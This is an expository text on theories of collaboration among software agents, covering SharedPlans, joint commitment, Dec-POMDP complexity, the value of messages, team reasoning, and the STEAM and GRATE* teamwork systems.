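In a full SharedPlan, the group has worked out the recipe down to the simplest actions, and someone intends to do each of them. People rarely get this far before they start. For example, Kate may begin chopping before the group has chosen a dessert. In a partial SharedPlan, the recipe may have gaps, some steps may not have anyone to do them, and members may not yet have checked new intentions against old ones. A plan can also become less complete, for instance when it turns out that someone can't do a step and the group has to revise its recipe.

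Two people with only a vague wish to have dinner some day do not have a SharedPlan. If their plan is partial, Grosz and Kraus require them to have a full SharedPlan for completing it. This prevents an endless regress, in which the plan for completing the plan is itself partial, and so on. The plan for completing it can be very general. For example, when Kate plans on her own, she might plan to find an appetizer recipe by calling her mother or looking in a cookbook, or plan to decide between them later. Similarly, someone who buys a bicycle in a box can plan to assemble it without knowing any of the steps, if she knows the instructions are inside and intends to follow them.

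Kate and Dan might also decide to buy the dessert from a baker. They then no longer need a SharedPlan for making it, or even a recipe. If Kate is to place the order, she must intend to, and both must believe that this will get the baker to make the dessert. Both must also intend that the baker be able to make it, so neither may knowingly interfere.

The baker, however, need not intend that their dinner succeed. Similarly, when Dan pays his son five dollars to chop onions, the boy may do it only for the money. Grosz and Kraus distinguish collaboration from contracting by whether the commitment is mutual. Grosz saw the same difference between a fellow house painter and a hired one.

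### Bratman's conditions

Michael Bratman used the term "shared cooperative activity" for joint activity in which the participants respond to each other's intentions and actions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other's efforts. *Joint Action and Development* (Butterfill, 2011) quotes Bratman's conditions for the shared intention behind such activity. Each of us intends that we do the activity, and that we do it because of both our intentions and by way of plans that mesh, meaning that the plans can all be carried out together. All of this is common knowledge between us. If I intend that we paint the house yellow and you intend that we paint it blue, we don't have a shared intention, even though each of us intends that we paint the house.

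Grosz and Kraus claimed that agents built to their specification will have all three features, even when they start with less complete knowledge than Bratman assumed. Commitment to the joint activity corresponds to each member's intention that the group act. Members support each other because they intend their partners to succeed and follow the rules about helping. The same intentions lead members to adjust their plans to each other's and pass on information, which makes them responsive.

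Bratman makes meshing part of what each person intends. In the SharedPlan model, Kate instead intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, and the rule against conflicting intentions keeps her from taking his pan. This is simpler to build into an agent because Kate's intention is about what Dan can do, not what he intends. But Grosz and Kraus went too far in saying that their model ensures meshing plans. As their own remarks about mushrooms show, it ensures only that members don't knowingly make plans that clash.

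### Why Dan says that the lasagna is done

Suppose Dan takes the lasagna out of the oven while Kate, in another room, is waiting to bake her puffs. Both theories can explain why he tells her the oven is free, but in different ways.

If the two are jointly committed to getting the lasagna made, Dan's weak goal is now to let Kate know it's made, because he has learned this privately. He doesn't have to know why she might care. If they are jointly committed only to making dinner, this reasoning doesn't apply, because dinner isn't ready yet. Levesque and colleagues also require people acting together to keep up the mutual belief that they are doing so, but that gives Dan a reason to speak only if his silence would make Kate doubt it.

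The SharedPlan explanation needs more reasoning. One route uses an axiom about indirect help, which Grosz and Kraus illustrate with Kate phoning Jon to ask him to collect Dan's child so that Dan can cook. Dan intends that he and Kate make dinner, and he believes that it isn't made yet. Under the axiom, he considers anything he can do that would enable someone else to get dinner made. Before he considers telling Kate the news, he must believe that it will let her start baking and that her baking will get dinner made. Even then he has only a potential intention to tell her, which he must still check against his other intentions.

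So joint commitment makes the report easier to derive, and it is safer when Dan doesn't know who is waiting for him. The SharedPlans approach requires Dan to have a fairly accurate picture of Kate's situation, but it can lead him to tell her ten minutes early that the oven will soon be free. It also gives him no reason to announce a finished step that nobody is waiting for. Tambe's STEAM later combined ideas from both theories.

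### Changing the plan, and what members owe each other

The 1996 definitions describe a group's beliefs and intentions at one moment. Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, argued that group activity differs most from individual activity in how intentions change. Someone who intends to make a tomato salad can decide alone whether to buy the tomatoes at the grocery store or the farmers' market. But if one of two cooks decides that they will make dinner at Martha's house and the other decides on Larry's, their plan fails, even though each filled in the missing detail sensibly.

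Grosz and Hunsberger therefore added a rule that members who intend for the group to act may update that intention only in accordance with the group's decisions. The rule binds subgroups as well as individuals. It doesn't apply to a step the group has given to one person, so Dan can still choose his own lasagna recipe.

A group may decide to begin a joint activity, choose a recipe, fix a detail such as the time, or assign someone a step. Each decision obliges the members to change their intentions to match. If a band decides that Bob will drive the van, Bob must intend to drive it and the others must intend that he be able to.

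People can make such decisions with a nod, but for programs a designer must specify what each agent may submit and when, which combinations of submissions count as a decision, and how everyone finds out the result. For example, a musician's software agent learns by e-mail of a chance to play on Friday. It checks the date against existing commitments and proposes the concert to the other players' agents. If they all agree, it announces the decision, and each agent adopts the intention that the band play. The agents may learn of the decision at different times, as long as all of them can eventually verify it. This requirement is weaker than the one the two generals had to meet to attack simultaneously, but some members may work from the old plan for a while.

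Philosophers disagree about whether sharing an intention creates obligations. Margaret Gilbert argues that it does, and that no participant can cancel the shared intention alone. She also holds that people can share an intention even if none of them personally intends to act on it. Bratman argues that people can collaborate without first making an agreement that obliges them to.

Grosz and Hunsberger built Gilbert's first two points into their model and left out the third, which they thought debatable. They also considered the model compatible with Bratman's view, because their rule about updating can govern intentions that arose without an initial decision. They used the model to answer Searle's example of two classes of business-school graduates, in which members of the second class make a pact to help humanity by each getting rich. In the model, only the second class has the intention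 that "we" help humanity, and its members can't revise that intention on their own.

This shows that obligations and ordinary intentions fit into one model, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Grosz and Hunsberger assume that a group decision creates obligations and do not explain why. That may be enough for software, where a designer can write the obligations in. Their approach also has the advantage that an agent can break an obligation it really had. Under the definition of a joint persistent goal, an agent that loses interest turns out never to have been committed.

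### How much must agents understand about one another?

All these theories require agents to reason about what their partners believe or intend. Butterfill argued that Bratman's account requires too much of this reasoning to describe the joint actions of young children. Several psychologists have claimed that from around their first birthday children do things jointly, such as tidying up toys with an adult, and that this helps them learn to understand other minds. If so, their first joint actions can't require them to have most of that understanding already.

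Bratman's conditions require each participant to have intentions about the other's intentions. To meet them, a child would need some grasp of how intentions work in planning. For example, a person who intends to visit an aunt and buy shoes in one evening has to limit the time for each.

Bratman eventually offered his conditions only as sufficient for shared intention, so there could be simpler ways to share one. Butterfill agreed that people can sometimes coordinate their plans without thinking about each other's intentions. For example, colleagues who often have lunch together at the same place and time need only set a date. But this relies on a routine, which doesn't help when the aim is new, the circumstances are unusual or the partner is unfamiliar. Young children sometimes act jointly with new aims or unfamiliar partners. Butterfill concluded that there is more than one kind of joint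 action, not that Bratman was wrong, and proposed a simpler kind based on shared goals instead of shared intentions.

Butterfill did not discuss SharedPlans, and his objection applies to them only in part. Kate's intentions are about what Dan can do, which is simpler than intentions about his intentions. But she and Dan must also have mutual beliefs about each other's intentions and plans, so an agent with no concept of a partner's intentions could not have a SharedPlan. This is less of a problem for an engineer than for a psychologist, because the engineer can supply the concept and doesn't have to explain how the agent learned it.

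An engineer is more likely to worry about how much reasoning the theory requires of agents. Grosz and Kraus would reply that they meant the definitions as a specification for designers, not as a program to be run, for instance in a theorem prover. The specification covers what collaborating agents must establish for themselves and what they must communicate. On this view, an agent might meet parts of it with a fixed routine, as long as it ends up with the right beliefs and intentions. Collagen, a system for building software assistants, later put SharedPlans to practical use.

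The specification leaves much of the engineering undone. It requires groups to have procedures for choosing recipes and agreeing on who does what, but Grosz and Kraus described designing these procedures as a large area of inquiry. They also admitted that requiring agents to believe they will succeed at whatever they intend to do is too strict. A probability threshold would be more realistic, but they had found no suitable way to compute one. They also left out how an agent should account for the time and computing power this reasoning takes when both are limited.

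## Theory: the cost of acting well together

Joint commitment and SharedPlans specify what team members should believe and intend, but not how much a message is worth or whether another plan would have served the team better. To answer such questions, researchers assign a numerical value to each outcome and look for the plan with the best average value.

Suppose two agents face two doors, one right and one wrong, and either door is equally likely to be the right one. Each agent gets a private signal that points to the right door 80% of the time, and the two signals err independently. The agents must choose at the same moment without talking. The team gains 10 points if both choose the right door, loses 10 if both choose the wrong one, and loses 5 if they choose different doors. If each agent follows its own signal, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, both are wrong with probability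 0.04, and they split up with probability 0.32. Their average score is:

0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 5 = 4.4

Without messages, no plan does better. The agents could guarantee agreement by always taking the left door, but then they would average zero.

### Planning for agents that see different things

The two doors are a very small case of a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In this model, the world is always in one of a set of states S. At each step, every agent i receives an observation from its own set Ωᵢ and picks an action from its own set Aᵢ. For two agents, the rest of the model consists of:

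- P(s, a₁, a₂, s′), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂;
- O, a table with the probability of each pair of observations;
- R(s, a₁, a₂), a single reward for the whole team;
- T, the number of steps, called the horizon.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. A policy specifies what an agent does after each sequence of observations it might have received. The aim is to find the joint policy, one policy per agent, with the highest expected total reward.

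A planner that knows the whole model works out the joint policy beforehand, and the agents separate only to carry it out. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of joint policies and the way the agents' policies depend on each other, not from conflicting goals or separate planning. With two signals and two doors, each agent has four policies (follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left, always go right), which makes 16 pairs. If the agents face three such choices in a row, with a fresh signal each time, each agent has 14 possible signal histories to plan for, and there are about 268 million pairs. With five choices, there are about 2 × 10³⁷.

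A huge number of candidate solutions doesn't prove that a problem is hard, because there may be a shortcut. A single agent, for example, can reduce its history to a probability for each state of the world and forget the rest. With two agents, this summary isn't enough, because what agent A should do depends on what agent B will do, which depends on what B has seen, and A doesn't know what B has seen.

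Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents has a joint policy that earns at least a given amount is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer that guessed a solution could check it in exponential time, meaning time that grows roughly like 2ⁿ with the size n of the problem's description. A NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in that class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows only like a fixed power of n, so no exact method can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues expected the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, but this rests on a widely believed conjecture.

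Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles from a given set can cover a huge square board when only certain tiles may lie next to each other. In the team version, the environment picks two squares at random and shows each agent one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the answers clash, for example if both agents got the same square and named different tiles, or if they got neighbouring squares and named tiles that may not touch. Neither agent knows which square the other got, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the entire board. Finding a perfect joint policy is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. If both agents could see both squares, they would only need a rule for choosing two tiles that don't clash.

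This first version left open whether two agents have an easier task when their combined observations reveal the exact state of the world. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed in the longer journal version that the task is no easier, because the agents can't pool their observations in time to act.

The theorem is about the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time, such as those where agents' actions don't affect each other's part of the world. But according to *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, the three exact algorithms that existed when it appeared could in practice solve only very small problems in reasonable time, which is consistent with the theorem.

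Many researchers therefore settle for good plans instead of the best one. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) gave up optimality to plan over longer horizons, partly by limiting how much of its history each agent remembers. They also calculated how well a team could do if it periodically learned the true state. A team without this information can't do better, so the gap between that figure and an approximate plan's performance is the most the plan could be improved.

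### What a message is worth

If one of the agents at the doors tells the other its signal and both follow it, they always choose the same door. It is the right one 80% of the time, so they average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.0. The message raises their average by 1.6 points. The whole gain comes from agreement, because each agent is still right only 80% of the time. In the 32% of cases where the signals differ, the silent team loses 5 points, while the talking team is right half the time and breaks even on average.

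A second message would add nothing. If the two signals differ, they cancel out, and the agents can do no better than pick a door together at random. If a message costs 2 points, they shouldn't send even the first. They could send fewer messages by agreeing that A speaks only when its signal points left, so that its silence means right. A would then speak half the time, and the arrangement would be worthwhile as long as a message cost less than 3.2 points and messages never got lost.

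Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages and their costs to the Dec-POMDP. At each step, agents observe, send messages, update their beliefs and then act. A message never increases the reward directly, but it can make up for its cost by changing what teammates do. They assumed that every message arrives instantly and intact and that every agent knows this, so the two generals problem does not arise. They also defined a team minimally, as agents with the same reward and no private goals. On their view, joint commitment and mutual belief are valuable only if they raise the team's reward.

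If sending messages carries no penalty, the best policy is to tell teammates everything one observes. Members who share everything can still work out what each would have known under any other policy, even one of silence or lying, and act as they would have then, so full disclosure can't do worse. It also gives all the members the same information, which turns the team's problem into the problem of a single agent that controls every member. This is why free communication makes planning so much easier in the middle rows of the table of Pynadath and Tambe's results. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, NP those for which it can check a guessed solution in polynomial time, and PSPACE those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Each entry means that the problem is complete for the class named.

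| What the members observe | No messages, or costly ones | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each member sees the whole state | P | P |
| Together, their observations reveal the state | NEXP | P |
| Even together, their observations may not reveal it | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP |

Planning can become easier while results get worse, as would happen if a designer moved a team to the bottom row by cutting off all its sensors. Problems marked "P" can also take a long time to solve, because the time grows with the number of states, and a realistic world may have an enormous number of them.

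Pynadath and Tambe then compared teamwork rules with the best possible behaviour in a simulated mission. Two helicopters cross enemy territory where a radar unit is hidden at a random point on the route. The escort can destroy the radar. The transport can't, so it flies low and at half speed until it knows the radar is gone. It may notice the destruction itself, or the escort may tell it. The team earns a reward for each time step that a helicopter spends at the destination, so flying low unnecessarily reduces the team's reward. Pynadath and Tambe varied two settings from 0 to 1: the cost of the message and how easily the transport notices the destruction.

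They tested an escort that always reports, following Jennings's rule based on joint commitment, and one that never reports. They also tested STEAM, which weighs the penalty for sending a message against the likely penalty for leaving a teammate uninformed. They compared all three with a "locally optimal" escort, which makes the best choice it can at the moment it destroys the radar. On average, always reporting scored 0.161 points below this benchmark and never reporting scored 0.160 below. STEAM scored 0.063 or 0.083 below, depending on how high its designer set the penalty for poor coordination. The largest losses were 1.000 for always reporting, 0.700 for never reporting and 0.587 for STEAM.

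The near tie between always and never reporting means little because it depends on weighting every combination of settings equally. Always reporting was worst when the penalty for sending a message was high and the transport would probably have noticed anyway, and never reporting was worst in the opposite conditions. STEAM usually came close to whichever was better. But under any given settings it either always sent the message or never did, whereas the best choice also depends on where the transport is. Even with a high penalty, a message is worth sending if the transport still has most of the route to fly.

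This result counts against a literal reading of joint commitment, under which the escort must always make sure that the transport knows. In many of the simulated settings, the best escort sometimes left the transport uninformed because the burden of sending the message outweighed its benefit. Designers should treat the duty to inform as a sensible default and relax it when communication is burdensome.

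Pynadath and Tambe also searched through all the policies and found a slightly better one that nobody had programmed. When the transport was likely to notice the destruction, the escort waited one step, checked from the transport's progress whether it was still flying low, and reported only if it was. This gained 0.011 points on average and 0.120 at most. The search took more than 150 minutes, while the locally optimal policy took under five seconds and STEAM's rule needs almost no computation. One small mission with a single message isn't enough to determine which rule suits a larger team, and the method requires the designer to know every probability and reward in advance. With that information, though, the designer can measure how far a simple rule falls short of the best policy.

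### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

In a Dec-POMDP, a planner chooses the joint policy and gives each agent its part. If the agents must choose for themselves, wanting the same outcome may not be enough. Gold and Sugden discussed this in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007), using a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ.

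High is the obvious choice. In an experiment that Gold and Sugden cite, 54 of 56 students chose it, both when it paid ten times as much as low and when it paid only slightly more. Yet standard game theory can't derive this choice from the assumption that both players are rational and know it. A rational player picks the best reply to what she expects the other to do, so she should choose high if she thinks the chance of the other choosing high is more than one in three, and otherwise low. But what she should expect depends on what the other player expects of her, and so on without end. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing her choice alone. Both choosing high is one, but so is both choosing low, and two agents used to playing low would each have a good reason to continue.

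One proposed solution is to assume that each player thinks the other picks at random, which makes high the better choice. Gold and Sugden accepted that this predicts the right choice, but found it unsatisfactory to explain success in such a simple game by assuming imperfect reasoning. Making the players kinder doesn't help either, because their payoffs are already identical, so a player who cares about her partner faces the same problem.

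Gold and Sugden's answer is that players can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" They call this team reasoning. A member first finds the combination of actions that is best for the group and then does her part in it. In their basic version, she may reason this way if it is common knowledge in the group that:

1. every member identifies with the group, in the sense of thinking of it as a single agent;
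2. every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible;
3. one particular combination of actions gives the highest payoff.

In Hi-Lo, that combination is high and high, so each player chooses high. Neither has to predict the other's choice first, because the same reasoning leads both to high.

Gold and Sugden also used this idea to say what makes an intention collective. Suppose two people repeatedly contest a resource, and by custom the first demands all of it and the second backs down to avoid a fight. Each intends to do his part and expects the other to do his, which seems to satisfy the core of Tuomela and Miller's account of joint intention, but they aren't acting together. On Gold and Sugden's view, whether intentions are collective depends on how people arrive at them. Two players who both choose high have collective intentions if they reached that choice by team reasoning,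 but individual ones if each chose high because he expected the other to. If this is right, an observer can't always tell from agents' behaviour whether they are a team.

Team reasoning starts from premises that have to be established some other way. Halpern and Moses showed that strangers can't create the common knowledge it requires by exchanging unreliable messages. A designer who builds both agents can write the premises in. But she could also instruct the agents to "choose high", so team reasoning is more useful for agents that will meet situations nobody planned for.

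### When interests conflict

Suppose two companies fish the same waters, and each uses a software agent to decide how much to catch. The payoffs, which cover two seasons, come from Gold and Sugden's version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B takes a moderate catch | B takes a large catch |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes a moderate catch** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A takes a large catch** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

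If B takes a moderate catch, A gets 4 from a large catch and 3 from a moderate one. If B takes a large catch, A gets 2 from a large catch and 1 from a moderate one. So A gains a point by defecting (taking a large catch) whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both defect, each gets 2, but each would have got 3 if both had taken a moderate catch.

Talking helps much less in the fishing game than in Hi-Lo. In Hi-Lo, a player who announces "I'll choose high" has no reason to lie, and a partner who believes her will choose high too. In the fishing game, A wants B to believe that A will show restraint, whether or not A intends to, and B does better by defecting even if B believes it. Pynadath and Tambe's proof that team members should tell each other everything when messages are free doesn't apply, because it depends on a shared reward.

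Installing a teamwork model in both agents would not remove the temptation to defect. Suppose the agents jointly commit to moderate catches. If both follow their rules, each company gets 3. But company A can earn 4 by changing its agent's program so that the agent confirms the commitment and then takes a large catch. Company B has the same opportunity. The incentive to defect has moved from the agents to their owners, whom the teamwork model does not constrain. The theorems about joint commitment do not rule out this deception, since they assume honest agents.

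If one company owned both agents, it could set each agent's reward to the total catch. The cells would then be worth 6, 5, 5 and 4, and a moderate catch would always be the better choice. Pynadath and Tambe in effect assumed this shared reward when they defined a team. Separate owners cannot set the rewards of each other's agents.

Even so, Gold and Sugden report that 40 to 50% of participants typically cooperate in anonymous, one-off prisoner's dilemmas played for money. Team reasoning could explain this, since a player who asks what "we" should do will favour the outcome that pays 3 each. Altruism could also explain it, since a player who cares about the total payoff will cooperate too. Hi-Lo is better evidence for team reasoning, because altruism does not explain how people play that game. The 40 to 50% figure comes from human participants, so we can't infer from it what a company's program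 will do.

Team reasoning can also leave whoever uses it worse off. Michael Bacharach developed a version for players who aren't sure that the other is reasoning as a team member. If such a player measures the group's success by the total catch, she should cooperate however unlikely it is that her partner will, because the total is 5 if only one player keeps to a moderate catch and 4 if both defect. But if her partner defects, she gets 1 while he gets 4. Sugden's version is more cautious. A player who adopts it does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others have adopted it too, much as a treaty takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it. Public commitments or long experience of how others behave could provide this assurance, but a company that plans to defect has good reason to make the same commitments and behave the same way beforehand.

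A more direct remedy is to change the payoffs. With a fine of 2 for any large catch, A would get 2 by defecting against a moderate partner and 3 by cooperating. Against a greedy partner, it would get 0 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Both companies would then want to install agents that cooperate, as long as someone could measure the catches and collect the fine. Similar fines could also stop two sellers from breaking an agreement to keep prices high, so their customers might prefer that the sellers defect.

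## Simulation: teams built on explicit teamwork models

In 1995 and 1996, Tambe and his colleagues at the University of Southern California entered teams of simulated helicopters in military training exercises. Each helicopter had its own pilot program and shared the simulated battlefield with people and hundreds of other agents. In a mission called Attack, a company of up to eight helicopters flies from its base to a holding point and waits there while one or two scouts fly ahead to examine the battle position. When the scouts report back, the others move up. The helicopters take cover, pop up to fire missiles, then regroup and fly home.

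At first the programmers wrote a separate plan for each occasion on which the pilots had to coordinate. One such plan made a scout tell the waiting helicopters that it had finished scouting. This worked with two or three pilots and few enemies. As the company grew and human pilots began to specify harder missions, it broke down in ways the programmers had not foreseen. Tambe listed nine examples:

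1. The commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
2. The company's only scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
3. One pilot processed its orders before the rest and flew off towards the battle position without them.
4. Only a scout reached the holding point, because all the other helicopters had crashed or fallen to enemy fire. It scouted the battle position anyway and then waited for a company that no longer existed.
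5. The orders did not make anyone a scout, and the company waited indefinitely at the holding point.
6. The commander sent instructions while some members were busy with other tasks. They missed the instructions and could not select appropriate actions.
7. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was evading but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour.
8. Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company failed to conclude that its mission was over.
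9. Two companies accidentally used the same radio channels. Interference destroyed a commander's first message, and its company waited indefinitely.

The programmers first responded by writing more special plans. But they could write a plan only after seeing the failure it was meant to prevent, new failures kept appearing as the missions grew, and plans written for helicopters were useless in other applications. Tambe traced the problem to how the programs represented their work. Each pilot had a list of its own activities, but the list did not show which activities belonged to the team or who else was taking part, so a commander could end an engagement as if it were a private task.

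### How STEAM repairs the failures

STEAM is a set of general rules that each pilot applies to whatever its team is doing. The pilots run on Soar, an architecture for building agents that organises an agent's activities as a hierarchy of "operators". Each operator has rules for when to start, what to do and when to stop. Tambe added team operators, which represent activities of the whole team or a subteam. Engaging the enemy is a team operator, while hiding behind a hill is an individual one. Waiting for the scouts' report is also a team operator, even though the scouts fly ahead while the others stay put.

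Each pilot also keeps a "team state", its own copy of the team's mutual beliefs, such as who the leader is and which radio channels to use. The pilots have no shared memory, so their copies could come to differ. To limit this, STEAM lets an agent change its copy only as part of a team operator, not whenever it learns something privately.

Before starting a team operator, the members commit to it through the exchange of requests and confirmations that Smith and Cohen had described earlier. This prevents a pilot that processes its orders early from flying off alone, and it makes a commander wait for busy members to reply. The leader repeats unanswered requests, so the exchange can still succeed if interference blocks a message. A member that initially prefers another activity defers to the leader.

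The members must also end a team operator together, so a member that privately learns that the activity is over must add this to the team state before it stops. The commander must therefore tell the company that the engagement is over, and the pilot that destroys the enemy vehicle must report that nobody needs a detour. The message can also include facts that the others need for their next step. For example, a pilot that sees a tank on the route tells the company to abandon the flight plan and evade, and adds the tank's position and direction. The designer specifies in advance which facts each next step requires.

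Some of the nine failures happened because the members did not realise that a teammate could no longer do its part. STEAM therefore lets the designer specify how a team operator depends on the members' roles:

- In an AND combination, the activity fails if any role goes unfilled. Waiting for the scouts' report combines the scouts' role and the waiting members' role in this way.
- In an OR combination, the activity can continue as long as at least one member can do its part. Engaging the enemy works like this, so the company gives up only when no member can fight.
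- One role may depend on another. In formation flight, every pilot depends on the lead helicopter.

A designer can combine these. If the team needs the attackers and at least one of two scouts, it can lose one scout but not both. Members also need a way to detect that a teammate has failed. In Attack they can see that a helicopter has been destroyed, but soccer players have to infer from a teammate's movements whether it is doing its job.

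When a failed role makes an activity impossible, the members jointly commit to repairing it. They look for an individual or subteam able to fill the role, and rule out any whose present role is just as critical. The substitute announces the change and gives up its old role. For example, a company whose orders did not name a scout can recover because a subteam's leader volunteers the subteam for scouting. If nobody can take over, the members agree that the mission has failed and fly home. This happens when the only scout crashes or when a scout is the only survivor, two cases in which the helicopters used to wait forever.

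### When a message is worth sending

If the pilots announced the beginning and end of every team operator, they would have to send many messages, which is dangerous in hostile territory. Tambe let agents skip messages that were not worth sending. He argued that this was compatible with joint commitment, which requires mutual belief rather than messages as such.

Suppose a pilot learns that a team activity is over. Let B be the benefit to the team of ending it in good order, τ the probability that the teammates do not already know, M the cost of the resulting miscoordination, and C the cost of a message. Assuming that the message arrives, the team can expect:

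- B − C if the pilot sends it;
- (1 − τ) × B + τ × (B − M) = B − τM if the pilot stays silent.

The pilot should therefore send the message when τ × M > C.

Suppose sending a message loses the team 2 points and confusion about a waypoint loses it 5. When the company passes a waypoint in clear weather, there is a 10% chance that the others have missed it. Silence then loses the team 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average, so the pilot says nothing. If the pilot sees an enemy tank, with the same 10% chance that the others have missed it, and confusion would lose the team 50 points, silence loses 5 points on average and the pilot should report the tank. In fog, the chance that the others miss the waypoint might rise to 60%. Silence would then lose 3 points on average, so the pilot should announce the waypoint too.

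These numbers are illustrative. STEAM itself used only the values low, medium and high. One rule treats a low probability combined with a high cost of miscoordination as a medium expected loss, which justifies sending a low-cost message. The designer supplied the costs, and the agents estimated the probabilities by rules of thumb, such as assuming that teammates in the same place can see the same things.

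The agents used a similar calculation to decide whether they needed to exchange requests and confirmations before starting a team operator. If the same members had just finished one activity together and only one next step was available, an agent assumed they would all take it. If it had picked at random among equally good steps, it assumed the others might have picked differently. An agent that wrongly skipped the exchange could stop and complete it later.

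Sometimes a pilot cannot tell whether an event really ends the team's activity. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a distant tank threatens the flight and a 50% chance that the others have not seen it, and the team loses 50 points if a real threat takes them by surprise. Staying silent then loses 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5 points on average. If sending a message loses 2 points and a needless cancellation loses 10, a message that cancels the flight loses 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 points on average, so the pilot should not send it. For such cases, STEAM has a milder message that warns of a threat without ending the activity. A false warning does no harm, though warning the team of a real threat is less useful than cancelling.

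### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

Tambe used STEAM in Attack and two other simulated settings: Transport, in which escorts protect helicopters carrying troops, and soccer for the RoboCup tournament.

| Setting | Largest team | Rules per agent | STEAM rules among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 | 1,575 | 283 |
| Transport | 16 | 1,333 | 283 |
| Soccer | 11 | 454 | 110 |

The Transport pilots reused all 283 rules, and Tambe did not have to write any new coordination rules. The soccer players used only 38% of them. They were not yet good enough at recognising when a teammate had failed, for instance in a pass, so they could make little use of the rules for monitoring and repair. Soccer is the more demanding test of generality, since Transport, like Attack, involves helicopters and uses the same simulator.

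The helicopter teams took part in about ten exercises, and the human pilots who had set their missions rated them favourably. In benchmark runs of Attack, STEAM prevented almost all of the earlier teamwork failures and dealt with all nine on the list. But Tambe designed it with those failures in mind, so this is weak evidence that it would handle failures he had not seen. Better evidence comes from a later change to the missions, when the pilots asked that the company evade enemy vehicles on its route instead of flying over them. Apart from the evasive manoeuvres, Tambe only had to add one condition under which the flight plan became unachievable, and STEAM's existing rules coordinated the change of plan.

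Tambe also compared three versions of the Attack team, each with four pilots and the same costs. The balanced team applied the message rule, the cautious team always communicated, and the reckless team communicated only when miscoordination would be very costly. He tested them in six conditions that varied such things as visibility, the cost of messages and who could hear the commander's radio.

The balanced team completed its mission every time. It sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them rose, and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also succeeded, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. In a further test with larger teams on a single workstation, the cautious team's simulation could not keep up with real time beyond six pilots.

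The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even in normal conditions. It had withheld a message because confusion would do only medium harm, although the teammates very probably lacked the information. When Tambe let all the pilots hear messages meant for the commander, the team got past that point, but it later stranded some members at the battle position.

In one Transport scenario, however, the reckless team completed its mission with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. At least some of the balanced team's messages were therefore unnecessary. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports reached the meeting point late, only the balanced team coped.

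This evidence comes from a few scenarios and from teams that Tambe and his colleagues had built themselves. He did not test what happens when a designer gets the costs wrong, a real possibility when people set them by hand. The three teams differed only in how freely they communicated, so the experiment tested the message rule, not the value of joint commitment.

### Joint responsibility in an electricity network

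An earlier experiment came closer to testing joint commitment itself. Jennings's *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* describes problems with GRATE, a general-purpose program for building cooperating agents. He and his colleagues had used it to find faults in an electricity network and diagnose problems in a particle accelerator's beam controller. The agents cooperated well until something unexpected happened. They then kept working on goals that one of them knew were obsolete, dropped tasks without telling whoever had requested them, and waited for results from tasks that others had abandoned. These failures closely resemble those of the helicopters, although the applications have little in common.

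Jennings responded with a model called joint responsibility, which he built into GRATE*, an improved version of the software. Levesque and colleagues' joint persistent goal commits members to an objective, and joint responsibility also commits them to the agreed way of reaching it. He treated the two commitments separately because dropping them has different consequences. If the objective is impossible or no longer matters, the team can stop, but if only the plan has failed, the team usually needs a new one. A member may drop its commitment to the plan if, for example, the plan won't produce the intended result or someone can't carry out a step. In either case, it must tell the others.

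Jennings and Mamdani tested the model on three agents that diagnose faults in an electricity network (*Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*, 1999, first published in 1992). One agent monitors the network for faults. A second identifies the faulty equipment, and a third works out which area has lost power so that the second can check its diagnosis. If the first agent discovers that a fault was only momentary, the other two are working on a problem that no longer exists.

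Jennings and Mamdani compared three ways of organising the agents:

- Responsible agents made a joint plan and told one another if it became untenable.
- Selfish agents also made a joint plan, but an agent that found it untenable simply stopped working on it.
- Agents in an "implicit" group made no joint plan but passed on information that they believed would interest the others.

When the joint work became pointless during a run, Jennings and Mamdani counted the processing cycles until each agent stopped. They averaged this wasted effort over the three agents and 100 runs. The responsible group wasted significantly less effort than the others, and the selfish group wasted the most. According to Jennings, the responsible agents' advantage was especially noticeable when plans were more likely to fail, and coordinating these agents took negligible extra processing.

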